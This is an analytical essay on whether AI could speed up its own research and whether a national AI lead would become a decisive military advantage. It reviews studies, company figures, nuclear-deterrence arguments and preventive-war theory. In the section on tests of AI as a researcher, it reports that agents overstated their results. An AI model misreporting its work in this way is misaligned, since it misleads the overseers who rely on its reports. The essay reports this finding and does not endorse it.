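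AIs doing the research might find a way around the problem, either by inventing designs that are far more efficient at today's scale or by combining many small improvements that work at any scale. Epoch's newsletter asks why people haven't already found such inventions if they are easy to find. That is a reasonable question about human researchers, but their record is much weaker evidence of what a workforce a thousand times larger could find.

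Epoch and Davidson lean towards opposite conclusions but give similar odds. Epoch puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at about 15%. Davidson puts the chance of an equally large increase in effective training compute, with no new hardware, at 10–40%. They disagree mostly about how to describe an outcome that both consider possible but less likely than not.

### Training data

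Better data may account for a large part of what researchers have measured as algorithmic progress. According to Forethought, OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for AI to learn from, and start-ups turn existing software into exercises in which AI has to reproduce it. Both methods rely on what people already know or have made, so AI will have nobody to copy once it is better than the best people.

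This seems the strongest of the data bottlenecks that Forethought considers, because a software intelligence explosion depends on data continuing to improve. Forethought answers that AI can make better data than it learned from. An AI that thinks about a problem for a long time can produce a better solution than its usual one, and developers can then train it to give such solutions quickly. It can also set problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. Making data this way would take more work and compute than copying experts, so progress would slow.

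Forethought argues that software improvement would still accelerate without human examples to learn from. If their absence makes every step take 50% longer, steps that were getting shorter will still get shorter. This is correct as long as the slowdown stays at the same percentage. But if good data gets harder to make as AI gets further beyond human ability, the slowdown grows with each step and $r$ falls. Forethought gives reasons to expect a constant slowdown but no measurements.

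Even a constant slowdown could matter more than Forethought's conclusion suggests. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long. But a twofold slowdown would cut Davidson and Houlden's median initial speed-up from eightfold to fourfold, which is less than the sixfold speed-up needed to make three years of progress in one year. By their weighting, the chance of reaching sixfold would fall from 60% to about 35%.

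A second problem, which Forethought calls the "paradigm tax", arises when AI invents something new. Current models understand the Transformer because they trained on millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it or using it. No such material would exist for a design that an AI invented last week. AI still needs far more examples than people do to learn something, so one good write-up would not be enough. The AI might therefore be a worse researcher when working with its own inventions than with human ones. It could generate many examples to learn from, but this would take resources. The problem would disappear once AI learned as efficiently as people.

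A shortage of data is less of a threat, because researchers can use the same data in every experiment and better software often needs less of it. Data could also run short after the explosion, since an AI that had learned to do AI research in a data centre would know little about the details of most other jobs. Forethought expects it to have invented learning methods that work in any field, much as AlphaZero mastered both Go and chess with one method. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, the AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. Companies might refuse to share such records, though Forethought expects most to give in once a competitor has automated.

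A shortage of data might do more to delay software-only improvement than to stop it. The internet has plenty of code but very little that shows how a good researcher decides which experiment to run.

### Tests of AI as a researcher

Two groups gave AI agents a whole research problem instead of a well-defined exercise. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) presents the first results of Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which tests whether a model can invent a training method as good as a recent human one that it has never seen. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time to run experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's performance gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but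 did not fully solve the problem, and they had already seen the human method.

These scores come from a single problem, and they compare the agents with a published method. People publish methods that worked, so this is a harder standard than what a typical researcher would find with the same budget. Claude Fable 5's score may also be artificially low, because Anthropic deliberately limited that model's ability to do frontier AI research.

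In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles its training data. Claude had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and separate credits for experiments. The original authors then graded Claude's papers as conference reviewers would, and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

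The agents did all the engineering. They debugged rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers, although nine of the eleven collaborators who had predicted whether they would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix expected that they would. They started with hypotheses much like the human authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, failed to build the detector it was working on, and wrote a paper arguing that such a detector was impossible. Both finished with more than half of their running budget unspent.

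A separate AI reviewer repeatedly rejected the drafts, for many of the same reasons the human experts later gave. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable AI reviewer could be very useful for training, because developers could reward an agent for research it approved. But every paper in the experiment was bad, so they can't tell whether this reviewer recognised quality or would have rejected any paper.

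A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same problems, although the model found a more realistic dataset. It also spent its $3,000 in just over two days, which left almost no money for writing the paper.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. These problems are unlikely to explain scores this low. A bigger limitation is that companies have since released stronger models, so the results are better evidence about which part of research is hard for AI than about what the best systems can do in December 2026.

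AI does much better when it can measure its own success. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe a project that tested whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the performance gap between training with poor supervision and training on correct answers. A team of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

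How much these weaknesses matter depends on what kind of work moves AI forward. Favaro and Clark argue that great ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. Gundlach's results support the opposite for algorithms, where two rare inventions produced most of the gain. Data improvements look more like the routine work Favaro and Clark describe. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended.

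### What AI companies report

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on AI speeding up a company's own research, but none of them directly measures how much faster Anthropic's models improve.

| Anthropic's figure | How Anthropic obtained it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers add 8 times as much code per day as in 2024 | Counted lines of code | Ignores quality and usefulness |
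| Researchers produce 4 times as much with AI as without | Took the median estimate in a poll of 130 staff | People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them |
| Claude makes training code run 52 times as fast, up from 3 times a year earlier | Gave each new model the same small test | Depends on how inefficient the original code was |
| Claude suggests a better next step than the researcher 64% of the time | Used a second copy of Claude to judge 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course | Falls to about 20% at moments when the researcher had chosen well |

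Anthropic acknowledges all these weaknesses and says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026), an outside reviewer, was harsher about a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting people to report their own productivity accurately.

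The test on training code is the most useful of the four for comparisons over time because its task stays the same. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make that code run four times as fast. The test result does not show that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast.

Large gains in one activity can produce a much smaller gain overall. By a rule known in computing as Amdahl's law, if a fraction $f$ of the work goes $s$ times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

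$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Suppose coding takes up half the time in a research project and becomes eight times as fast. The whole project then goes 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double its speed. This is the same calculation as the bottom row of the table for compute, where $\rho$ is −1. Anthropic has already run into this problem, as human reviewers couldn't keep up once Claude was writing most of the code.

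The best estimate of the overall effect is still METR's, which is that AI has roughly doubled the pace of research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR also saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is evidence against a very low speed limit, but we can infer little from it about a limit of ten or thirty times the normal pace, because twice the normal pace is far below both. Anthropic's compute has also grown, so the estimate can't show what AI would achieve on fixed hardware.

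Other companies have published less. OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the final training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI's 81-page document on the models' abilities and risks doesn't mention this. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also reported that the amount of text its models generate per researcher had more than doubled, but this measures how much staff use AI rather than how much they benefit from it. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that, according to Google's documentation, Gemini 4 Argon has not reached Google's warning thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research.

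The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, describes agents that write code, repair research systems and run experiments, and in some projects test their own ideas. In every case, people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

### Experiments that could settle the dispute

Epoch AI suggests repeating the comparison of old and new algorithms in much larger training runs. If the newer algorithms' advantage kept growing with scale, the case against a software-only explosion would be much stronger. The same experiments could separate the effects of better data and better algorithms. Epoch also wants estimates of how quickly the later stages of training are improving, since most existing estimates cover only pretraining.

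A direct test of the compute bottleneck would be to give randomly chosen research teams far less compute than others and compare what they discover. If the teams with less compute did nearly as well, that would indicate that researchers can replace large experiments with thought and small experiments. The best test here would use AI systems as the researchers, because they may differ from people in how well they learn from small experiments.

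Better records of ordinary research would also help. Epoch AI has divided the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated how far AI automates each on a scale from 0 to 5. Repeating the ratings every few months could show whether the remaining human work was shrinking or whether a few tasks, such as choosing what to study, were delaying the rest. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more unpublished papers.

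Few organisations could run the largest of these experiments, because testing whether an idea works at the frontier takes a frontier-sized training run. Even a company that ran them would have trouble distinguishing a mild bottleneck from none. For a team given ten times as much AI labour and the same compute, the formula predicts a speed-up of 3.2 with no bottleneck ($\rho = 0$) and 2.8 with a mild one ($\rho = -0.2$), a difference too small for most studies to detect. The difference is clear only with about a thousand times as much labour, and a company with that much would probably have automated its research already.

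## Would a lead in AI become a decisive military advantage?

Even if the bottlenecks turn out to be mild and AI research in one country speeds up sharply, that country will have a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) only if its lead grows and it can turn the lead into military power that others cannot resist. An enormous lead might still not bring dominance, because nuclear weapons let a much weaker state do unacceptable damage to a stronger one.

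### The arithmetic of a lead

Imagine that one state enters a phase in which AI improves ten times as fast as before, and that its rival enters the same phase six months later. During those six months the leader makes five years' worth of progress at the old pace, while the rival only gets to where the leader began. A gap of six months has become a gap of five years. For a speed-up of $k$ and a delay of $L$ years, the gap $G$, in years of progress at the old pace, is

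$$G = k \times L$$

This is the earlier formula for the extra lead, with the original head start added back in.

As in Bostrom's example, the rival is still six months behind, so the leader has only six months to exploit AI of a given quality before the rival has it too.

The gap is very sensitive to the assumptions, as the following variations on the example show.

| Change to the example | Largest gap, in years of progress at the old pace |
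|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| AI improves only three times as fast | 1.5 |
| The rival imitates the leader and starts after three months | 2.5 |
| The rival steals a month-old copy of the leader's AI and improves it equally fast | 0.8 after the theft |
| AI reaches a ceiling after three years' worth of progress | 3, falling to 0 within ten months of the leader's start |

With the ceiling, the leader gets as far as it can in under four months and then has to watch the rival catch up.

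Theft may be the most likely of these changes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of security for AI companies, whose top level means a company can withstand the best-resourced state attackers. Companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and a few months of quick fixes would not get them to four or five. The United States might also be the country that trails, and CNAS advises it to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first.

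A thief would still need chips to run what it stole. If a chip shortage limited it to five times the baseline pace of progress while the leader kept up ten times that pace, the gap would widen again by five months' worth of baseline progress every month. The leader might also use its AI to improve its security enough to prevent a second theft, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede.

A rival could sometimes learn the leader's technical secrets without spies. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) point out in OpenAI's *AI and International Security* that a good enough AI could rediscover them by itself. British intelligence invented public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years, but outside researchers eventually came up with the same idea and published it. AI could make such rediscoveries much faster. This would also help the leader, probably more than the rival, because the leader's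 AI would be better at working out the other side's secrets.

### How far apart are the United States and China?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models that anyone can download with the best closed models on sale. On 3 December 2026, the leading downloadable model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a closed model had first reached its score on a combined index of benchmarks 93 days earlier. This lag was 64 days when Kimi's developer released the weights in November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

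Other measures give a larger gap. Epoch AI finds that open models have trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The most natural explanation is that some developers train their models, deliberately or not, on material close to the public questions. None of these comparisons includes unreleased models, so the gap between the two countries' best systems could be larger or smaller.

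With a delay of 93 days, a tenfold speed-up would put the leader two and a half years ahead. The twofold speed-up that METR estimates for Anthropic would give a lead of about six months. AI would have to speed up military research nearly eightyfold to produce the 20-year technology gap that Aschenbrenner thinks separated the two sides in the Gulf War.

China is much further behind in computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient. Two sites are a poor guide to national totals, and Segal's figures for large clusters in May 2025 imply a fivefold difference.

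This difference could matter more once AI does the research, because chips would then determine the number of researchers as well as the number of experiments. In Davidson's formula for the pace of software progress, a country with five times as many of both progresses five times as fast. Duplicated work would reduce that advantage, and neither country puts all its chips into one project. Still, a country with a fifth of the chips might never match the leader's pace, as the rival in the worked example eventually does.

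Whether Chinese companies can keep up also depends on how they have stayed so close with so few chips. If they mainly invented more efficient methods, they could probably continue. But if they relied on imitating American models, for example by training on the models' answers, the gap would widen as soon as American companies stopped releasing their best systems, as would happen in an intelligence explosion inside a company's data centre.

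China may not be trying very hard to close the gap in the most advanced AI, either. CNAS describes China's approach to AGI as a messy mix of aims. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide Chinese AI companies the way it guides those in Silicon Valley.

### When an economic lead compounds

A lead can also grow through the economy, without self-improving AI. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), the RAND study of competing blocs, examines the leader's advantages in AI quality, breadth of AI use and hardware. Ordinary capital, such as factories, then adjusts either quickly or slowly. The advantages multiply together. If the leader's AI makes each worker, human or artificial, twice as productive, and wider use gives it three times as much effective labour, its income per person is about six times the follower's once investment has caught up.

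Leaving hardware aside for the moment, let $q$ be the leader's advantage in quality and $u$ its advantage in use, both as logarithms. After the initial head start has faded, they change according to

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = a\,u - f_q\,q \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{du}{dt} = b\,q - f_u\,u$$

Here $f_q$ and $f_u$ are the rates at which the two advantages fade as the follower copies and catches up. The number $a$ is how much the leader's AI improves from wider use, which provides experience and data, and $b$ is how much better AI encourages wider use. If both advantages fade on their own, the lead erodes when

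$$a\,b < f_q\,f_u$$

and compounds when $ab$ is the larger product.

In Sytsma's "scaling wall" case, which resembles a plateau, both advantages fade at 25% a year, so each would halve on its own in a little under three years. The feedbacks are 0.05 and 0.1. Their product, 0.005, is far below the product of the fade rates, 0.0625, so the two blocs return to parity. In the "development flywheel" case, the advantages fade at 20% a year but both feedbacks are 0.9. The lead compounds because the product of the feedbacks, 0.81, exceeds that of the fade rates, 0.04.

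An intelligence explosion makes $f_q$ negative. A lead in quality then feeds itself, and the gap widens whatever the other numbers are.

A shortage of chips slows the leader at first, because it can't earn money from AI it has no chips to run. But the leader can reinvest its extra income in chips, while the follower has less to spend. The follower then falls further behind in hardware, a gap Sytsma calls a moat, even if it can copy the leader's software fairly easily.

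Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values and gave the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months. In about half of them, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years. About a fifth had conditions in which the lead would erode. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a newsletter article about the study, puts the median time to the hundredfold gap at about ten years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one.

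That half depends on the values Sytsma chose to sample, so it should not be read as a probability. He drew the rate at which a quality lead fades or grows evenly from a range of values, and five-eighths of that range makes the lead grow on its own. About 2,500 of the runs therefore began with something like an intelligence explosion built in, and 1,942 of these ended in a hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so did. The simulations give good reason to think that an intelligence explosion would be economically decisive if one country kept it to itself, but rather weak reason to expect a hundredfold gap without one.

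Sytsma's results also suggest that a follower could do little about an explosion once it was under way. The policy tested was to slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware, starting when the leader was already five times as rich as the follower. The strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without an explosion and in 12% of those with one.

The model has only two blocs, assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and leaves out accidents and loss of control. Its feedbacks also keep the same strength however large the gap becomes. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster the further behind they were, the gap could become very large but finite instead of growing forever.

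Most importantly for a DSA, the model describes income, not military power. A leader a hundred times as rich as the follower that put a tenth of its income into hardware would spend ten times the follower's income on it every year. It could presumably buy an overwhelming conventional army as well. But the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States still can't dictate to Russia on matters Russia considers vital.

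### From capability to power

The comparison with Russia comes from Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security with Nikita Lalwani at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in November 2025, they argued that disputes between nuclear powers depend less on wealth or weapons than on which side cares more and will run the greater risk. As long as a state can retaliate, even a far more advanced rival has to leave its core interests alone.

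Another reason for doubt is that a DSA may require a lead of many steps, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest. AI at level 30 might be decisive against a country at level 15 but achieve little against one at level 29. A country with very advanced AI could therefore easily defeat one that had only today's systems, but perhaps no country will ever have so large a lead, because its rivals' AI would have improved too.

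Whether a lead is decisive then depends on how much progress separates one level from the next, which nobody knows. If a level is a year of progress at the old pace, the five-year gap in the worked example falls well short of 15 levels. To get 15 levels ahead with a tenfold speed-up, the leader would need a head start of a year and a half. Theft and imitation therefore matter even when they leave the rival some way behind, since the rival only has to stay close enough to deny the leader a decisive advantage.

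Even a large lead in AI capability would have no military use until armed forces applied it. CNAS warns that converting AGI into power could sometimes be unworkable. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared a military that can't absorb AI to a person at a feast with their jaw wired shut.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

To defeat a rival's second-strike capability, a state has to destroy the rival's nuclear weapons before they can be launched, prevent the order to launch them from getting through, or shoot down the missiles in flight. Combining these methods might work even if none of them was good enough alone.

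Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Winter-Levy describes how AI might find them by combining faint signals from many sources, including sonar, sensors that measure how a steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and satellite radar that picks up slight wakes on the surface. Underwater drones could then follow any submarines they found. Pruet and colleagues add that AI might discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic detectors practical at sea.

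The main obstacle to finding nuclear submarines is physical. A searcher has to cover tens of millions of square miles of water that blocks radar, using sound that the ocean distorts and partly drowns out. The submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided underwater. Drones have limited endurance and trouble communicating secretly, and the defender can jam sensors or play recordings of submarines through loudspeakers. Russia and China also keep their submarines mostly in waters near home, where they can interfere with foreign sensors.

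Submarines have been vulnerable before. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. But tracking most of them is a long way from destroying them all. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose a rival has ten at sea, and an attacker has a 95% chance of finding and sinking each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of getting all ten is

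$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

To have a 95% chance of getting all ten, the attacker needs about a 99.5% chance of getting each one. In practice the chances would not be independent, because a decoy that fooled the attacker once would probably fool it repeatedly.

Missiles on trucks, which China and Russia have but the United States does not, look more vulnerable. American intelligence agencies probably already collect more images and signals than their analysts can examine, and China displays its launchers in parades, so AI would have plenty of pictures to learn to recognise them from. AI could greatly shrink the area an attacker would have to search and bomb.

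The main obstacle here is deception, much of it cheap. Lalwani mentions netting over roads, convincing dummy vehicles, and short moves at night or under cloud. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, but a good decoy might still fool them. In a crisis the defender could also shoot at the satellites.

### Missile defence, cyberattack and new weapons

An attacker that could shoot down the few missiles that survived its first strike would not need that strike to be perfect. Cost has always made this difficult. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, gives the example of a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor. At those prices, the side building interceptors goes bankrupt first. If AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000, the advantage would reverse, and a country could afford to put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

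Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, because much of that cost is engineering and administration. But a tenfold cut would only bring the interceptor in this example down to $1 million, the same as the missile. The evidence for even a tenfold cut is thin. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, one of which spends about half its money on research and administration and the other 70%. If AI did all of that work for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a tenfold cut, production itself would also have to become 70–80% cheaper. Some of this is plausible, since production also involves engineers, and expensive components often contain cheap parts. For example, a satellite's star tracker can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware.

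A shield of this size would also be hard to hide. Rivals would see the launches and have years to build more missiles or look for other ways to deliver a warhead.

Cyberattacks on command systems would be cheaper and easier to hide. Winter-Levy and Lalwani regard them as perhaps the most plausible way to prevent retaliation. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, but leaders still need working networks to connect them to their weapons. AI has become very good at finding software flaws, but Pimpale thinks outright control of warning systems is unlikely and expects AI to be more useful for confusing or delaying them.

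The main obstacle is that the attacker can't rehearse. It can test malware on a copy of the rival's network, but it can't be sure that the copy is accurate, and a trial on the real network might reveal the flaw the malware exploits or start the war. The same is true of any first strike. Lalwani asks us to imagine a president hearing that an AI has located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president would have to believe it and fire hundreds of warheads, relying on a system that nobody had tried. A system that was 95% effective against 400 warheads would leave 20.

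Mass-produced autonomous weapons, such as drones, could give a country overwhelming conventional strength. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who doubt that AI will quickly bring military dominance, because armies will still need large numbers of weapons. That makes manufacturing the main obstacle, especially if robotics improves more slowly than software. Even a vast drone army would not protect its owner's cities from retaliation. Drones might help to destroy launchers and command posts, or do so much damage below the level of nuclear war that the victim would struggle to decide when to respond. The second approach would not amount to dominance, because it could easily start a nuclear war by accident.

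AI might also invent weapons that nobody has thought of, a possibility that is hard to argue against. Pruet and colleagues note that quantum methods for breaking codes and the gene-editing tool CRISPR both came as surprises. But a surprising weapon would undermine deterrence only if it could disarm the rival, and to do that it would have to work against every part of the rival's arsenal the first time anyone used it at scale.

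More accurate versions of existing weapons may matter sooner. Pimpale cites a 2017 study by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press on how nuclear missiles are becoming more precise. Missiles accurate to within a few metres could destroy silos with very small warheads and little fallout. Pimpale estimates that a first strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, so leaders would have one less reason to hold back.

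### If rivals have no time to adapt

Most of these obstacles depend on the defender responding, for example by building decoys or quieter submarines. People who expect a very fast intelligence explosion reply that defenders would have no time to do this, and Winter-Levy accepts that they might not. If AI improves the attacker's forces faster than other states can protect theirs, there will be periods when those states' weapons are vulnerable. Slow bureaucracies could create such periods even without an intelligence explosion.

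Speed helps some methods far more than others. A leader with a six-month head start can't use it to fill the oceans with sensors or put tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit, however good its designs are. But within days it could use better AI to reinterpret images and signals it had already collected, or to search for flaws in a command network. Rivals are also least likely to notice these improvements. A very fast intelligence explosion is therefore a much greater threat to truck-mounted missiles and command systems than to submarines.

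The leading state would also have to act quickly. It would need to check the AI's conclusions, revise its war plans and prepare thousands of steps without alarming its rival, and its leaders would have to trust a system only weeks old. AI could do much of the planning, but it could not provide the missing test.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have another answer to the argument about speed. They argue that the faster AI improves, the greater the risk that people lose control of it, in which case no state would have a decisive strategic advantage. This is a good reason for a government not to race, but it is much less reassuring to the country that is behind, which would be in danger whether or not its rival controlled the AI.

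Defenders can sometimes respond quickly too, because hiding a weapon often takes less technology than finding it. An army can put up nets, send out dummy trucks and drive its launchers faster without advanced AI. But it has to know that it needs to, and it gets no warning when a rival analyses old satellite pictures in a data centre abroad.

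## When would expecting a rival's decisive advantage lead a state to attack?

A government that expects no warning of a rival's breakthrough has a reason to act before it happens. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger, even though the rival is not about to attack. Political scientists have a good explanation of why even a cautious government might choose one.

### The commitment problem

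In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states ever fight. Both sides lose lives and money in a war, so some settlement should exist that both would prefer. One of Fearon's answers is the commitment problem. A state that is gaining power may offer a fair settlement now, but it can't credibly promise to honour it once it is strong enough to demand more.

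An invented example shows how this can lead to war. Two states are dividing something worth 100, of which 10 comes this year and 90 comes later. Each has an even chance of winning a war today, but next year the rising state's chance will be 95%. The winner would take everything. The declining state would lose 15 from the fighting itself, so attacking now is worth 50 − 15, or 35, to it. Next year, a war would be worth at most 4.5 to it (5% of the remaining 90), and the rising state would have no reason to give it more. Even if the rising state hands over all of this year's 10, waiting is worth at most 14.5, which is less than 35, so the declining state attacks.

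A promise of 40 to the declining state would suit both sides better than war. The declining state would get 40 instead of 35. The rising state would keep 60, whereas war would give it an even chance of 100, minus its losses from fighting. But the rising state would have to hand over at least 30 of the 40 next year, when nothing could force it to.

A smaller shift in power might not lead to war. If the rising state's chance of winning rose only to 55%, the declining state could still get 25.5 by fighting next year (45% of 90, less 15), so the rising state would have to offer it that much. Together with this year's 10, the declining state would get 35.5, slightly more than it would get by attacking now. The danger of a preventive attack therefore depends heavily on whether AI changes the balance of power suddenly or gradually.

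In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND gives Japan in 1941 as a case of strategic desperation. The United States was building a navy that Japan could not match, and in the summer of 1941 it cut off the oil that the Japanese fleet depended on. Japanese leaders doubted they could win a long war, but they expected their position to keep getting worse, and in December they attacked Pearl Harbor. Fear of decline was not their only motive, since Japan was also trying to conquer China. Mueller finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the AI race would feel much as Japan's leaders did.

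In another chapter of the same collection, Fearon doubts that AI will create this problem between nuclear powers. Much like Winter-Levy and Lalwani, he compares a crisis between such powers to an auction won by the side willing to run the greater risk. If he is right, AI could make one state far richer and better armed without much changing what a nuclear rival can expect to keep. A government that is less sure of its nuclear forces might still fear the shift, and Mueller argues that such beliefs affect deterrence more than the actual rate of progress towards AGI does.

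### How a change of belief can tip the decision

A simple formula illustrates the choice. Let $q$ be the government's estimate of the chance that its rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). Let $s$ be the chance that a strike would prevent this, $L$ the loss if the rival succeeds, and $W$ the loss from the war a strike would start.

If the government waits, its expected loss is $qL$. If it attacks, it pays $W$ for certain and still suffers $L$ if the rival was going to succeed and the strike fails, so its expected loss is $W + q(1-s)L$. Attacking is better when

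$$q \times s \times L > W$$

With $L = 100$, $s = 0.5$ and $W = 20$, the threshold is $q = 0.4$. A government that puts $q$ at 0.35 waits, while one that puts it at 0.45 attacks, even if both see the same rival. Small changes of opinion about the five conditions for a DSA can produce a difference this large. Raising the probability of each condition from 0.8 to 0.85 raises the probability of all five together from 0.33 to 0.44, which is enough to switch the decision from waiting to attacking.

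The other numbers matter as much as $q$.

| Change to the example | Threshold for $q$ |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4 |
| The rival spreads its chips over many sites, so $s$ is 0.25 | 0.8 |
| The government trusts its nuclear forces to limit the loss, so $L$ is 50 | 0.8 |
| The war would cost 60 | 1.2, so the government never attacks |
| The government uses covert sabotage, with $s$ at 0.2 and $W$ at 5 | 0.25 |

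Sabotage is less likely to work than a strike in this example, but it becomes worthwhile at a much lower level of fear. A government that could choose either would do nothing while $q$ was below 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.5, sabotage would have the better expected result, and above 0.5 a strike would. A government that grew steadily more afraid might therefore try hacking first and later launch a missile strike. Mueller points out that if the downsides of an attack are small enough, a state has little reason not to try it even when it will almost certainly fail.

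The formula is no help to someone who puts no limit on what a superintelligence could do, because the threshold falls towards zero as $L$ grows. Fearon describes the same problem. He argues that if AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build it first would also make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such power.

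The United States faced a similar choice in the early 1960s, when it seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall in *Superintelligence Strategy*. State Department planners concluded in 1964 that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify a risky attack. In terms of the formula, they thought $L$ was too small. China tested its first bomb that October, and the United States never attacked the programme.

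### RAND's framework

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory of preventive war to AGI and worked through three scenarios. RAND later published a version called *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, which Jack Clark of Anthropic discussed in his newsletter. The framework has four variables, according to Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*:

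- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
- how well the available preventive measures would work
- what those measures would cost
- how inevitable leaders think a conflict with the rival is, including a conflict in which the stronger rival makes excessive demands without fighting.

The first three correspond roughly to $L$, $s$ and $W$. The last also affects $L$, because a rival's superiority is much less frightening if the rival is unlikely to use it, as with Canada, which does not plan for war whenever the United States gets a better weapon.

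In RAND's analysis, the risk of attack is highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and expect the change to be rapid and the first state to keep its lead. Clark infers that slow diffusion would make war less likely, because a country that was behind would feel it had time to catch up. So if two governments are looking at the same Chinese or American data centres, one that expects AI to level off, or expects institutions to absorb it slowly, has less reason to attack than one that expects an intelligence explosion.

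Burdette and Demelash think war is unlikely, but they conclude that a state would be more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's, even though the state that is behind has more to fear. A state that already had AGI would know what the technology could do, and might use it to plan a more effective attack with fewer losses. A state with a six-month lead would also have those six months to decide whether to let its rival catch up.

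These are judgements based on theory, and "low" could mean many things. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) provides a little evidence that beliefs matter in the way the framework implies. It reports on a series of RAND exercises about how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. How much time they thought was available depended partly on what they took "AGI" to mean, so a disagreement about the definition could bring a government closer to an attack.

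### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. No state would try to dominate through AI, because it would expect its rivals to disable the project before it was finished. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position.

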